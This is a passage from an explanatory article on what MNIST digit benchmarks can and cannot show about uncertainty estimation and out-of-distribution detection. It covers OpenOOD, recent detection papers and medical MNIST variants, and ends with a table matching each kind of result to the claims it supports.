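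Most of these findings have causes that don't depend on what the images show. Temperature scaling, for example, is fitted only to clean data, whether the data are digits or advertisements. SVI's lead has no such explanation. A digit result is more likely to carry over if its cause is known and doesn't involve black backgrounds, centred objects or small networks.

### How researchers use the digits now

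In 2022, training on MNIST was still a standard test for detectors of unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, included four such tests, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the familiar sets. For MNIST, it classed notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as near unfamiliar sets, although Valdenegro-Toro counts Fashion-MNIST as far. A separate test used six of the ten digits for training and treated the other four as unfamiliar, so the familiar and unfamiliar images did not differ in framing. *OpenOOD* also noted that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, and that a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% was no longer considered valuable.

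The next version dropped MNIST as a training set. Zhang and colleagues criticise the first version for relying mostly on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, and argue that larger ones matter more. They kept MNIST only for testing networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, as one of four datasets very different from the training images.

Two recent detection papers train on CIFAR and ImageNet and use digits only as far unfamiliar images. *STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) uses a statistical test to compare a new image's distances to its nearest training images with those images' distances to their own neighbours. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply the loss curves around a trained network's weights. For CIFAR-10 networks, its main measure of curvature was about 6 times as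 high on near unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, and about 17 times as high on far ones.

A network trained on CIFAR-10's colour photographs should easily detect that MNIST digits are unfamiliar, because they are grey images on a black background. A program that only checked whether an image was in colour would flag every digit as unfamiliar. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, and it provides no evidence about uncertainty in reading handwriting.

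Not every dataset with "MNIST" in its name contains digits. Löhr and colleagues trained on BloodMNIST and PathMNIST, which are collections of medical images. On corrupted BloodMNIST images, accuracy fell clearly as the damage increased, but the sets of possible predictions from earlier credal methods barely grew. The sets from Löhr and colleagues' own method, which compares each image with nearby training images, grew much more. They also caution about detection tests in general, citing an argument that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks and ensembles concerns the label, not whether the image comes from a different source.

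Researchers still often train Bayesian, evidential and low-precision networks on digits. Examples from 2025 and 2026 include *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, *GEM-FI* and *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*. Using digits is easiest to justify when testing whether a new kind of network can work at all, and harder to justify for methods that add little computation, since their designers could test them on photographs too.

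### What each kind of result supports

| Result | What a researcher can claim | What needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| A method ranks first on perturbed digits | It is the best of those tested for these digits and these changes. | Its rank on photographs, or under other changes |
| A method fails on digits | It doesn't work on every kind of image. | Whether it fails elsewhere, since the cause may be specific to digits |
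| A method fails on digits for a general reason | The same failure is likely wherever the reason applies. | How severe the failure is on other data |
| A new Bayesian method or chip works on digits | The idea is feasible on a small network. | Whether it works on larger networks |
| Two methods keep their order on several datasets | The order will probably hold on similar data and changes. | Very different data, or a different use of uncertainty |
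| A photograph network flags MNIST digits | It can detect images very unlike its training data. | Whether it detects unfamiliar images that look similar |

A post office reads handwritten digits, so a result on MNIST is more relevant to it than one on ImageNet, and it has good reason to doubt that the best method for photographs is also the best for postcodes. But images of today's envelopes differ in pens, scanners and framing from images of the forms that NIST collected decades ago. A few thousand labelled digits from the post office's own mail would be a better basis for choosing a method than either dataset.
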